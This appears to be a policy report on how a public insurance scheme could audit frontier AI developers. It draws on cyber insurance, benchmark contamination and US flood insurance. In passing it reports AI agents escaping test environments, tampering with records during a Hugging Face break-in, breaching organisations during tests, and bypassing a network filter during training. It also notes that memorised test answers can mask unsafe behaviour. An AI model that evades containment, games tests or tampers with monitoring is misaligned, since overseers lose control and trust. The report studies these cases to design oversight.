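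But 96% of companies said they had the software that enforces secure settings. If the same share held among the companies in the claims comparison, the 4% without it accounted for about 19% of the companies with incidents. An insurer could have avoided those customers by asking one question, but the answers would not have helped it distinguish among the other 96%, which accounted for the remaining 81% of companies with incidents. With only five or so frontier developers, there might be no such outlier to turn away.

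As with Cyber Essentials, careful habits probably explain part of the ratio of 5.58. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a review of cyber risk research, that simple statistical relationships can give spurious results about security measures.

Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed many such studies and found that two measures were consistently the most effective. The best was managing the systems a company exposes to attackers, followed by fixing flaws quickly. An insurer can check part of both by scanning a company's internet-facing systems from outside, and the company cannot pass the scan by writing a better security policy. Insurers took up external scans as ransomware spread, according to slides shown to US insurance regulators and published by their national association, NAIC (2024).

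Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about the cyber insurance market. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the best-performing quarter paid out, on average, a 29% smaller share of premiums than the market did. They attribute this partly to insurers choosing customers carefully, requiring security controls and giving advice.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. If 20 insurers are ranked by losses and the best five are compared with the average, a gap will appear even if only luck separates them. A low payout relative to premiums can also mean that an insurer charged more. However, Trout and colleagues point to specialist insurers, such as Beazley, that combine cover with security services and report similarly low losses, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the whole gap.

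### A coding test that wore out in 18 months

SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI models write software, using 500 real problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones. AI companies soon routinely reported their scores when they launched models, and OpenAI tracked progress in these skills as part of its safety framework.

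OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In many cases the tests required a detail that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail.

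About 82 of the 500 problems were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

The audit also found the opposite error. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them showed that it had memorized a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions. This could have happened without anyone cheating, because the problems were public and companies train their models on public code.

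OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test as well.

These errors would matter if a public scheme used such a score, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that scored above 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every sound problem honestly would not trigger the rule, while one that had memorised answers to the faulty problems might. Memorisation would be more dangerous in a test of safeguards, because a model trained on the published list of harmful requests could refuse all of them and still answer them when they were reworded.

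### What the remedies cost

Unannounced checks make it harder to prepare specially for an audit. They were part of the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. An AI auditor could choose at random which week of agent records to inspect, or which safeguard to attack, without telling the developer in advance. The fees would be modest, but outsiders would need standing access to sensitive models, which would give thieves another way to steal them. Such checks also don't help with risks that the auditor cannot measure, so in the staffing example four people would still be working on errors.

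Changing the criteria from year to year addresses that problem better, because a developer that does not know whether the auditor will examine misuse or errors cannot safely neglect either. But someone must first invent a usable test for errors and then keep writing new questions. OpenAI describes privately written tests as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret. If the test runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record the questions, so the auditor may be able to use each one only once. Using new questions each time would make it harder for officials to compare one year's results with the next. A developer that lost cover after failing questions it had never seen would probably go to court. Publishing the topics in advance and keeping only the questions secret would weaken its case.

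A developer cannot easily fake good results on actual harm, so data on harm are the best measure where they exist. No such data exist for catastrophes, so a scheme would have to use smaller incidents and near misses. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident records because people suing the insured companies could obtain them. They doubt the data will improve unless regulators require it.

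Incident counts can become a target too. Suppose two developers each have 20 escapes from test environments in a year. One monitors 95% of its agents' activity and finds 19, while the other monitors 40% and finds eight. A scheme that refused cover to developers with more than ten known incidents would reject the more watchful one and give both a reason to look less carefully. The scheme should penalise developers for incidents they hid or could easily have found, and be more lenient about those they reported. The incident database that CSIS proposes would be modelled on aviation's safety reporting system. With leniency, some developers will keep their cover after serious mistakes, and if reports are confidential, victims may lose evidence they need.

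Penalties for false statements have to be large to deter them. If auditors catch one lie in five, a developer that saves $20 million by lying about a safety measure must face a penalty of more than $100 million. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Federal law lets the US government recover triple damages for knowingly false claims on public money, but three times a $26.5 billion payout is $79.5 billion, which few developers could pay. Fines would deter more if officials could impose them before an accident, while the developer still had money to lose.

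Heavy penalties would also push developers towards statements too vague to be false. The scheme should therefore write the questions itself, and make them specific enough that an auditor could catch a false answer. For example, it could ask what share of agent activity the developer's monitor examined in May, rather than whether the developer monitors its agents appropriately.

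## How often eligibility must be rechecked as models change

An audit finding from May may no longer be true in September. A developer can drop a safeguard after the audit, or its models can become capable enough to get past safeguards that worked earlier. AI developers change their models within weeks, so their eligibility probably needs rechecking more often than in flood insurance, where review cycles of several years may be enough because rivers change slowly.

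A scheme could recheck developers on fixed dates, after particular events, or continuously. Current laws and bills mix dates and events.

| Law or standard | Checks by date | Reports or checks after an event |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer reviews its framework yearly and summarises risks from internal use, normally every three months | Developer's report on each new or substantially modified model; incident report within 15 days |
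| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure statement every two years | Developer's report on each new model; incident report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer updates its framework yearly; outside audit yearly from 2028 | Developer's report on each new or substantially modified model; incident report within 72 hours |
| EU code | Developer assesses its framework yearly and updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | New report if the case for a model's safety weakens; incident report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
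| Great American AI Act draft | Outside audit every six months; developer reviews its framework yearly | Developer's report on each new or substantially modified model; incident report within 15 days; extra audits if officials order them |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside compliance audit yearly; for the largest developers, a verifier's assessment at least every six months | Developer's report on each new or substantially modified model; incident report within 72 hours; extra assessments if officials order them |
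| AIUC-1 | Technical tests at least quarterly; certificate renewal yearly | None in the testing schedule |

The California intervals come from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* and *SB 53* (2025). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) summarise the Illinois duties.

In the American texts, developers write their own reports on new models and can publish them on the day of release. Only the European code normally requires outside tests. California also lets each developer explain in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would let the Commerce Department set the criteria for a new report, and the FRONTIER Act would require it to.

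### Checks by date

A fixed date is the simplest trigger. The auditor goes through the whole standard again, and cover continues until the old certificate expires.

Suppose a developer stops the $20 million safety measure from the earlier example on a random day, and the next audit discovers this. With yearly audits, the lapse lasts six months on average and adds about $13 million to the state's expected payouts. With six-monthly audits, it lasts three months on average and adds about $6.6 million. A second audit each year, costing $1 million, would be worth the money if the chance of such a lapse were above about 15% a year. A strategic developer would drop the measure the day after an audit, so audit dates should be hard to predict.

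More capable models are harder to allow for. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the same rate. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

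If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a shorter and a longer estimate of *d*, both for tasks that models complete half the time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
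| Four months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

The choice of trend changes the yearly figure almost fivefold. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day doubling time may be too short. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to confirm that the trend has continued. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

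The growth figures are more useful for judging how long an auditor's tests will stay relevant. Suppose a model can handle five-hour tasks, and the auditor tests it on tasks of up to ten hours to leave a margin. If task length doubles every four months, the developer's models will handle ten-hour tasks in four months. For the test to last a year, the auditor would need 40-hour tasks, about a working week for a skilled person. Such tasks are expensive to write and slow to run.

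Some of the evidence behind a certificate is also already old when the auditor signs it. If an audit takes three months and the certificate then lasts twelve, the oldest evidence is 15 months old at expiry. The length of tasks that models can complete would have grown about 13 times in that period. The scheme should count a certificate's life from the start of testing, which would give the auditor and the developer a reason to finish quickly.

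### Checks after an event

Event triggers can keep up with a developer that changes its models several times a year. Suppose an auditor passed Anthropic at the end of March 2026, after examining the models then on sale. Trout and colleagues note that the company unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June, Anthropic published a system card (its safety report on a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In July, ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test, published scores for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026), and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

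Anthropic made five launches before a six-monthly audit would have been due, when a yearly certificate would still have had six months to run. Some of these launches may have been modest updates, but someone has to examine a model to know that.

Release dates would still be a poor trigger on their own, because several serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing or training:

- In the July break-in at Hugging Face, almost all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.
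- Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models was internal, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
- In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

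The U.S. House texts partly address changes to models used internally. Both define a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, so training a stronger model for internal use would not count. But the House's FRONTIER Act would make verifiers assess risks from internal use too. It also treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, while California requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have been reportable under the Act, and officials could then have ordered an extra assessment.

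A public scheme could write its triggers around what has changed, and limit each recheck to the matters the change affects.

| Event | What the auditor re-examines | Cover in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Training run above an agreed size | Containment of the model and security of its weights | Continues |
| Wider internal use of a new model | Monitoring of agents and their permissions | Continues for a fixed period |
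| Major public release | Safeguards against misuse, with the tools that customers will have | Continues for a fixed period |
| Release of open weights | Dangerous abilities after someone has removed the safeguards | Excludes that model until the check is complete |
| Serious incident | The control that failed, and similar controls elsewhere in the company | Continues, if the developer reported the incident promptly |

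Open weights need the strictest rule because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall or repair the copies. Both House texts count releasing them as a substantial modification, but a report published on the day of release would be too late to prevent harm.

The scheme would depend on developers to declare their training runs. An auditor working at AAL-2, the highest level that Brundage and colleagues considered practical in the near term, could not rule out an undisclosed run. The scheme should therefore treat concealing a run much more severely than reporting one late.

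### Annual policies and too few auditors

Weil doubts that fast-changing models make insurance unworkable. Commercial liability policies usually last a year and cover everything the company does, and insurers adjust the price as its activities change. For workers' compensation, for example, they set a premium from the employer's estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year.

An AI insurance policy would cover the developer, not a particular model. A new frontier training run, a switch to open weights, or abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated would prompt a new assessment. The insurer would handle ordinary updates through its usual monitoring.

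This works well for models that are never released to the public, because the policy covers the company's internal work from the start. It also avoids a new contract for every update. But payroll is easy to count, while finding out whether a model's abilities exceed the evaluated range requires testing. If the developer does that testing itself, it largely controls when the insurer reassesses the model. An outsider should run a short, standard set of tests on each new model, and a high score should trigger the full assessment.

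Weil's approach also needs auditors, who are already scarce. Suppose five developers each need one full audit and four assessments of material changes a year, or 25 assessments in total. If each assessment took a team three months, the work would take 75 team-months, more than six teams could do in a year. A developer launching models at Anthropic's 2026 pace would also release two or three more during a three-month audit.

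Narrower rechecks make the plan feasible. If the five yearly audits still took three months each but the 20 event checks took two weeks each, the total would fall to 25 team-months. Three teams could manage that with time to spare. They would still struggle when rivals launched models in the same month, which is likely, because developers respond to each other's releases.

The FRONTIER Act would help a little by letting a verifier subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist while remaining responsible for the whole. A small biosecurity laboratory could then test whether a model gives help with weapons without learning to audit an entire AI company. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, so groups with financial ties to the developers would still be excluded.

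Two weeks is enough to repeat known tests, but probably not to develop new ones. An auditor that finds an unfamiliar ability may need months to decide whether existing safeguards are adequate. The scheme should let the auditor extend the check in that case, so that it doesn't have to pass or fail the model on poor evidence.

### Continuous monitoring

Some facts about a developer are easy to track every day, such as the share of agent activity that its monitor examines, the number of unread alarms, and who has access to the model weights. The auditor checks these as they arrive, without waiting for a set date or event, and cover continues unless one of them crosses an agreed limit.

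The Great American draft would require federal rules on when a large developer needs continuous oversight. The FRONTIER Act drops that requirement and lets the verifier decide how often to report, as long as it reports at least every six months. The verifier can then respond to rising risk without waiting for new rules, but it could lose the client by setting a strict schedule. A public scheme should set the minimum reporting frequency itself.

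Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with the companies that supply AI models to monitor their customers' controls. This makes sense when the customer is a business using another company's model. In a public scheme for frontier developers, the supplier is the insured company, so the data would come from the party that gains most from a good result. The auditor would need direct access to the records, or at least regular spot checks of them. Those checks should look for tampering by the models, as in the Hugging Face attack, as well as by the company.

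Continuous monitoring, like unannounced checks, misses dangers that nobody is measuring. It works best for security and containment, alongside event-driven tests for new abilities and a yearly audit of management and of whether the framework is adequate.

### Cover while a recheck is under way

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that had passed a developer but later decided it no longer controlled its risks adequately would have seven days to tell the developer and the Commerce Department. The developer would then have seven days to describe its remedy, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on it. The department would receive the description and the opinion within 28 days of the verifier's decision that the controls were inadequate.

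The developer could keep using the model throughout, unless officials ordered it to stop because a catastrophe was imminent. The Act's section on assessments would impose fines for missing these steps but not for an unfavourable opinion. An insurance scheme would have to decide how an unfavourable opinion would affect a developer's cover.

Ending cover on the day of the verifier's warning would be simple, but it would leave victims without the public layer when an accident is most likely. It would also give developers a strong reason to argue with the verifier or hide new evidence from it. Leaving cover unchanged until the next yearly audit would be too generous to developers.

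Provisional cover is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a change has raised a developer's chance of the $40 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.2% a year. Keeping the public layer in place for 28 days would add about $2 million to the state's expected payouts. The scheme could charge the developer that sum and let it keep full cover while it fixed the problem. If the verifier still found the fix inadequate after 28 days, the scheme could exclude the new model and continue to cover the rest of the company.

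Excluding one model from coverage could lead to disputes when several models work together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. The policy would need to state whether it covers a loss when the excluded model caused only part of the damage.

If every change to a model suspended cover, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would have to choose between leaving it in place and losing its insurance. The scheme should therefore let developers make urgent safety repairs at once without losing cover, and report them within a few days.

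A policy must also state which date determines eligibility when harm takes time to appear. Thieves might copy a developer's model weights in May, while the developer holds a valid certificate, and use them in an attack in September, after the certificate has expired. If the September date determined cover, victims would lose the public layer even though the developer met every condition at the time of the theft. Using the date of the security failure would be fairer, but investigators may have trouble establishing it.

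### Rechecking the test itself

An auditor that repeats outdated tests on schedule may learn little. The FRONTIER Act would require each verifier to explain how it would keep its methods up to date, and officials would have to revoke its licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. The Commerce Department would also review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year.

The rules that determine which developers face these duties are less flexible. The department would review the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations at least every two years, but it could only raise it. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, a model just above the threshold today could be matched by one below it, and the department could not lower the threshold to cover the new model. A public scheme should be able to lower its thresholds as well as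 raise them, because a developer outside the rules can still cause a loss that the state ends up paying for.

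## How US flood insurance gates cover and grades its price

Standard homeowners' policies in the United States do not cover flood damage, so Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968. The programme sells cover only in communities that control building on land likely to flood, which is a pass-fail gate. Since 1990 it has also charged less in communities that do more than the minimum, which is close to grading premiums by audit. No other public scheme combines a pass-fail gate with graded prices on this scale.

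The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the federal flood insurance programme. At the end of 2025 it had over 4.57 million policies, with more than $1.3 trillion of cover, and it collects about $4.6 billion a year from policyholders. *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* (Horn, 2026), testimony to Congress by a Congressional Research Service specialist, gives these figures. Private companies sell and service most of the policies, but the government bears the losses. Premiums have fallen far short of claims after the worst hurricanes. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017, but the programme still owed the Treasury $22.5 billion in March 2026.

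### What a community must do to join

A "community" can be a town, county, state or tribe, as long as it has power over building in a flood-prone area. Joining is voluntary. The community sends FEMA an application, certified copies of its building rules and a formal resolution stating that it intends to comply. In March 2026, 22,745 communities were participating.

FEMA's maps mark land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. On that land, a community must require a permit for every development and prevent building that would make floods worse for the neighbours. It must also make sure the lowest floor of a new home is at or above the height FEMA expects floodwater to reach. An older building has to meet the same height rule if repairing it would cost at least half its market value. Owners dislike this "50% rule" because raising a house is expensive.

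Residents can buy a federal policy only if their community passes the test, so even a careful homeowner in a town that fails cannot get one. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) explains that in a town that passes, FEMA can refuse cover only for a property that the state or community has declared in violation of the rules. FEMA therefore depends on local officials to report violations by their own residents.

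### Checking thousands of communities

FEMA has mainly checked compliance through visits. A specialist tours the flood-prone areas, notes new buildings and major repairs, and compares them with the community's permits and certificates of floor height. A visit takes one to seven days.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined these visits in Florida and Texas, where residents held almost half of all policies. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020) covers January 2008 to July 2019, when FEMA aimed to visit every high-risk community every five years.

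| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk communities | 156 | 177 |
| Share for which FEMA met its five-year goal | 13% | 5% |
| Share with no visit in more than 11 years | 13% | 31% |
| Visit records that stayed open for three years or more | 29% | 23% |

A record should stay open only until the community has fixed its faults. FEMA officials couldn't tell GAO whether the old open records concerned unresolved violations or forgotten paperwork, so FEMA did not know which communities were failing its test. GAO had to assume a closing date for 166 Florida records that had none, so the Florida figure may be too high.

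FEMA blamed a shortage of staff. In 2019 it had about 120 specialists and gave grants for another 130 in state governments, or one for every 90 communities in total. These specialists also help after disasters, so a bad hurricane season means fewer inspections in the states that need them most.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) cites two reviews that FEMA commissioned, which estimated that 70% to 85% of communities comply with the minimum standards and that 58% to 70% of buildings fully comply when completed. If those rates still hold, 3,400 to 6,800 participating communities fall short of the standards, but their residents can still buy cover.

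FEMA has since redesigned its checks. In *The Redesigned NFIP Compliance Audit Program* (2024), it told state officials that it had audited 34% of communities in the previous five years and wanted to reach 60%. Under the new system, which FEMA planned to start in July 2025, a community first assesses itself. An auditor then reviews the community's rules and asks a fixed set of scored questions, and looks more closely only if the score is low.

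Some officials who tested the new audit wanted the score to include violations found in buildings. FEMA replied that this was beyond its budget for now, according to its *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Compliance Audit Reports* (2024). A community with orderly procedures could therefore score well even if some of its new houses are built too low. GAO had closed all four of its recommendations by September 2024, after FEMA showed it new guidance, tools and records software. The new audits were not due to begin until later, so the closures don't show that the audits work better.

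In June 2026 FEMA announced that states would carry out the audits from then on. *New FEMA NOFOs Bring CAP Changes, CTP Funding Cuts* (2026), from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, reports that the grant for this and other state work stayed at $15 million. That is about $660 a year for each community. The association may favor more funding because it represents the officials who must do the extra work, but $660 would not pay for many site visits.

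### Probation, suspension and the way back

FEMA treats communities that don't adopt the rules very differently from those that don't enforce them. When FEMA issues new flood data, a community has six months to adopt adequate rules. If it misses the deadline, it loses eligibility on a date fixed in advance. A community that adopts the rules but doesn't enforce them goes through a longer process, set out in the federal regulation, eCFR's *Suspension of community eligibility*.

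| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Warning | FEMA lists the violations, gives the community 90 days to fix them, and writes to every policyholder |
| Probation | Cover continues, but each policy costs $50 more a year |
| Notice of suspension | The community has 30 days to argue its case, and FEMA must give 30 days' written notice before it suspends |
| Suspension | Nobody in the community can buy or renew a federal flood policy |
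| Reinstatement | Officials reaffirm the rules and show what they have fixed, and FEMA may wait up to a year or impose probation |

The regulation sets no deadline for FEMA to begin this process after finding a violation. GAO found that FEMA's guidance had none either, because officials preferred to help communities improve and saw probation and suspension as a last resort. In the public AI scheme, a late audit report could end eligibility automatically, as late paperwork does in the flood program, but officials would need a deadline for acting on a broken safety promise.

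The $50 probation surcharge has not changed since 1992. The average policyholder pays about $1,000 a year, so probation adds roughly 5%, and a careful owner pays the same surcharge as a neighbour who broke the rules. Probation probably works mainly by putting political pressure on local officials. FEMA must issue a press release and tell every policyholder why the bill is going up, and the officials face those policyholders at the next election.

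### What a suspended community loses

FEMA estimates that only about 4% of US homeowners have flood insurance, so losing access to it might not worry many towns. Congress therefore added other penalties for towns that are suspended.

The largest is probably housing finance. Federal agencies may not provide loans, grants or guarantees to buy, build or repair property in the community's high-risk flood areas. The ban also covers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from banks. Houses there would be harder to sell, even for people who have never wanted flood insurance.

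A suspended community also loses some disaster aid, according to FEMA's *Disaster Assistance When a Community is Not Participating* (2024). After a flood, households in the high-risk areas can still get help with rent and temporary housing, but they can get help with damaged property only if flood insurance would not have covered it. If a public building is uninsured, FEMA reduces its aid by the amount a standard policy would have paid. Suspension does not affect household aid after a tornado or an earthquake.

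If a community outside the flood insurance program qualifies and joins within six months of a disaster declaration, its households may again be eligible for aid for damaged property. A town can therefore wait to join until after a flood, although it cannot buy insurance for that flood.

A similar link could draw in the $10 billion developer from the earlier example, which preferred to stay outside a voluntary scheme. If Congress did not want to make cover compulsory, it could make cover a condition of something the developer wants, such as federal contracts.

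### How the grade works

FEMA grades communities through its Community Rating System. A community must fully comply with the minimum standards before it can join. It then earns points for 19 kinds of activity, such as telling residents about flood risk, keeping land free of buildings, and running a warning system. Every 500 points moves it up one class, from Class 10, which has no discount, to Class 1, which requires 4,500 points. Each class adds 5 percentage points to the premium discount, up to 45%.

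The discount applies to only part of the bill. FEMA (2025) calculates it on the premium for the building, its contents and the cost of rebuilding to modern rules, after removing fixed charges and any discount for the owner's precautions. In Portland, Oregon, a 25% discount saves the average policyholder in high-risk areas $365, according to FEMA's *NFIP Community Rating System*. That implies a premium of $1,460 before the discount. The table uses that figure for one household and assumes another $250 in charges that the discount does not reduce.

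| | Town in Class 8 | Town in Class 5 | Town on probation, discount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium before discount | $1,460 | $1,460 | $1,460 |
| Discount | 10%, or $146 | 25%, or $365 | None |
| Other charges (assumed) | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Probation surcharge | None | None | $50 |
| Yearly bill | $1,564 | $1,345 | $1,760 |

If the town rises from Class 8 to Class 5, the household saves $219 a year. In a town with 10,000 such policies, residents would save $2.19 million a year, which could justify hiring several people to do the work. If the town went from Class 5 to probation and lost its discount, the household would pay $415 more, a rise of 31%. The discount is a much stronger incentive than the surcharge.

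Verification is light for discounts of this size. A contractor visits when a community joins and then every five years, or every three years once it reaches Class 5, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System*. In the years between, the community itself certifies that it is still doing what earned its class. After a three-year check, FEMA wrote to St. Augustine, Florida, in August 2025 that the city had risen to Class 4, and its 30% discount took effect in April 2026.

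By October 2025, 1,504 communities had joined the rating system. They made up 6.6% of communities in the programme but accounted for more than 72% of policies. Two were in Class 1 and 26 in Classes 2 to 4. The rest, about 98%, had discounts of 25% or less.

FEMA also prices each property's own risk through Risk Rating 2.0, a method it finished introducing in April 2023 that bases the premium on the features of the individual building. The community discount then takes the same percentage off for everyone. Craig Poulton, whose company sells competing private flood insurance, argues that this undercuts the new method, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. His objection is still reasonable, because a good warning system may protect a whole town but will not reduce every household's expected damage by the same share. Legal limits on yearly increases further weaken the link between price and risk,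 and GAO estimated that 95% of policies might not reach their full risk-based price until 2037.

### Whether better rules and better grades reduce losses

There is fairly good evidence that building homes higher reduces flood damage. FEMA looked at 23 homes in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, that owners had raised after a hurricane damaged them in 2005. According to GAO, the homes suffered significantly less damage in a 2012 hurricane. Comparing the same homes in both storms rules out differences between careful and careless owners, but the storms differed and the sample is small. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the worst damage in Texas was to older homes that did not meet the minimum standards.

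FEMA estimates that the minimum standards save almost $2.4 billion a year in flood damage. This is more than half of what the programme collects from policyholders, but the estimate is the agency's own and depends on assumptions about what people would have built without the rules.

The evidence for the grades is weaker. CEPR, a think tank in Washington, cites research that found almost 6% less flood damage in Class 5 communities in some high-risk Gulf Coast states. Class 5 households get a 25% discount, about four times the reduction in damage. If premiums would otherwise match expected losses, a Class 5 household with a full premium of $1,000 a year would pay $750 but still cost the programme about $940. Other policyholders or the Treasury would have to cover the $190 difference. One finding from a few states can't establish the right discount for the whole country, and an informed public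 or open land may have benefits that don't appear in claims. But FEMA raises the discount in equal steps of 5 percentage points, and losses are unlikely to fall in equal steps.

As with Cyber Essentials, the members chose to join and might have had lower losses anyway. But they might instead have been more prone to flooding, because towns with more policies save more from a discount and also tend to be the ones that flood.

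Researchers can reduce both biases by following communities as they move between classes and comparing each one with a non-member with similar flood risk. Even then, one hurricane can cause more damage than ten quiet years, so they need many communities and a long record, both of which the flood programme has.

### Lee County after Hurricane Ian

After Hurricane Ian devastated Lee County in southwest Florida in September 2022, many owners faced the 50% rule, which requires them to raise a house if repairs would cost at least half its value. If repairs to a $200,000 house cost $110,000, or 55% of its value, the owner must raise it. If officials value the same house at $240,000, the repairs come to 46% and the owner can rebuild at ground level.

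The local governments were under pressure to help residents avoid this expense. WLRN (2024) reported that Cape Coral, the county's largest city, relaxed some of its stricter rebuilding rules, and that the county argued publicly with FEMA over a change to the 50% calculation. Even so, in February 2023 FEMA confirmed that the county's unincorporated area (the part outside any city) would stay in Class 5 with a 25% discount.

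Thirteen months later, FEMA told the county and four of its municipalities that it would withdraw their discounts from 1 October 2024. The decision affected 125,000 policyholders (Frank 2024, *FEMA stuns Florida with pricey hurricane penalty*). E&E News estimated the discounts at $35 million to $40 million that year, or about $300 per policy. Kelley (2024) reported that FEMA feared the governments had not stopped owners of badly damaged homes from rebuilding at ground level.

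Furious local officials complained that FEMA had informed them by phone and told them they could not appeal. Mike Greenwell, who chaired the county commission, said the decision seemed "punitive". But letters that FEMA sent to county officials in 2023, obtained by WGCU (2024), suggest that they had some warning. On 3 April members of Congress wrote to FEMA's administrator to protest (Office of Representative Donalds, 2024).

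FEMA backed down within weeks, giving the communities 30 more days to send documents. Its talks with them uncovered a series of "miscommunications", according to the Miami Herald's *Southwest Florida may keep flood insurance discounts after all as FEMA reevaluates*. The agency then let the unincorporated area keep its discount while the county prepared a plan, due on 18 November, to fix the remaining problems. Cape Coral Breeze's *Lee County maintains Community Rating System classification and NFIP policyholder discounts* (2024) reported in November that the county would stay in Class 5.

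Fort Myers Beach, a small town in the same county, fared worse. FEMA warned policyholders there that they could face the $50 surcharge from 18 November 2024 and lose their discount from April 2025. It added that a community placed on probation could not rejoin the rating system for at least two years after probation ended. FEMA then put the town on probation. After lifting the probation, it sent staff to decide whether to restore the town's 25% discount, according to Fox 4's *FEMA visits Fort Myers Beach to evaluate flood insurance discount reinstatement*.

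The record does not show whether the county kept its discount because it had more voters and more allies in Congress or because its violations were less serious than the town's. FEMA's threat led to months of work on permits and records in the county, even though the discount there never lapsed.

The procedure was also weak. The regulation requires FEMA to give a community 90 days' written warning before a $50 surcharge, yet FEMA announced by phone the loss of a discount worth about $300 per policy. A scheme that grades AI developers should set out the notice, evidence and right of appeal for a downgrade as carefully as for an exclusion, because a downgrade can also be expensive for the developer.

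### Discounts without inspections

In March 2026 FEMA cancelled its contract with the private company that administers the Community Rating System, according to ASFPM's *NFIP Code Blue*. ASFPM said this put yearly recertifications, verification visits, promotions and new applications on hold. FEMA denied planning to pause the system, accused a contractor of spreading false information, and said it was looking for ways to simplify the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lake County appeals to lawmakers regarding flood insurance premium discounts*. FEMA also told a New Hampshire town that discounts it had already approved would continue, the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript reported.

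If the floodplain managers are right, a Class 5 town could stop doing the work that earned its grade and keep the 25% discount, while a town that improved would gain nothing. The government would still be paying for good grades, but without knowing whether communities deserve them. To avoid this, an AI scheme could let each grade expire after a year unless an auditor renews it. Developers would then have a strong reason to complain if the government stopped paying auditors.

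Congress has extended the flood insurance programme through 35 short-term laws since 2017, and it let the programme lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025. FEMA cannot issue new policies during a lapse, so even residents of fully compliant communities could not buy one. An AI developer that spent $20 million a year to qualify for cover would want more certainty than this that cover would be available.

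A council set up by President Trump proposed larger changes in May 2026. It wants to move some policies gradually to private insurers, which had 643,467 flood policies that month compared with FEMA's 4.55 million. The Congressional Research Service warns that private insurers might take the safer properties and leave FEMA with the rest. It also thinks building rules would become harder to enforce, because FEMA's power depends on its ability to withhold insurance. Residents of a suspended town could buy private cover, although they would still lose access to federally backed mortgages. The Service says the council would keep the rating system but reform it.

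### A few developers instead of 22,745 communities

FEMA's standard is based on engineers' estimate of how high water will probably rise in a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A surveyor can then measure whether a floor is above that height, and two surveyors should get nearly the same answer. Nobody can yet state a safe level for an AI model in this way.

Flood claims are also frequent enough for FEMA to learn from them where its standard fails. GAO (2026) told Congress that properties that have flooded repeatedly and still lack flood protection make up about 2.5% of policies but 48% of claims by value. FEMA can find these properties in its own records, but a scheme for AI catastrophes would have to identify its worst risks before the first claim.

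Missed visits are the best-documented weakness of the flood programme. An AI scheme could avoid them at modest cost because there are few AI developers. FEMA's 250 specialists could not keep up with more than 22,000 communities, but a team of that size could examine five developers continuously.

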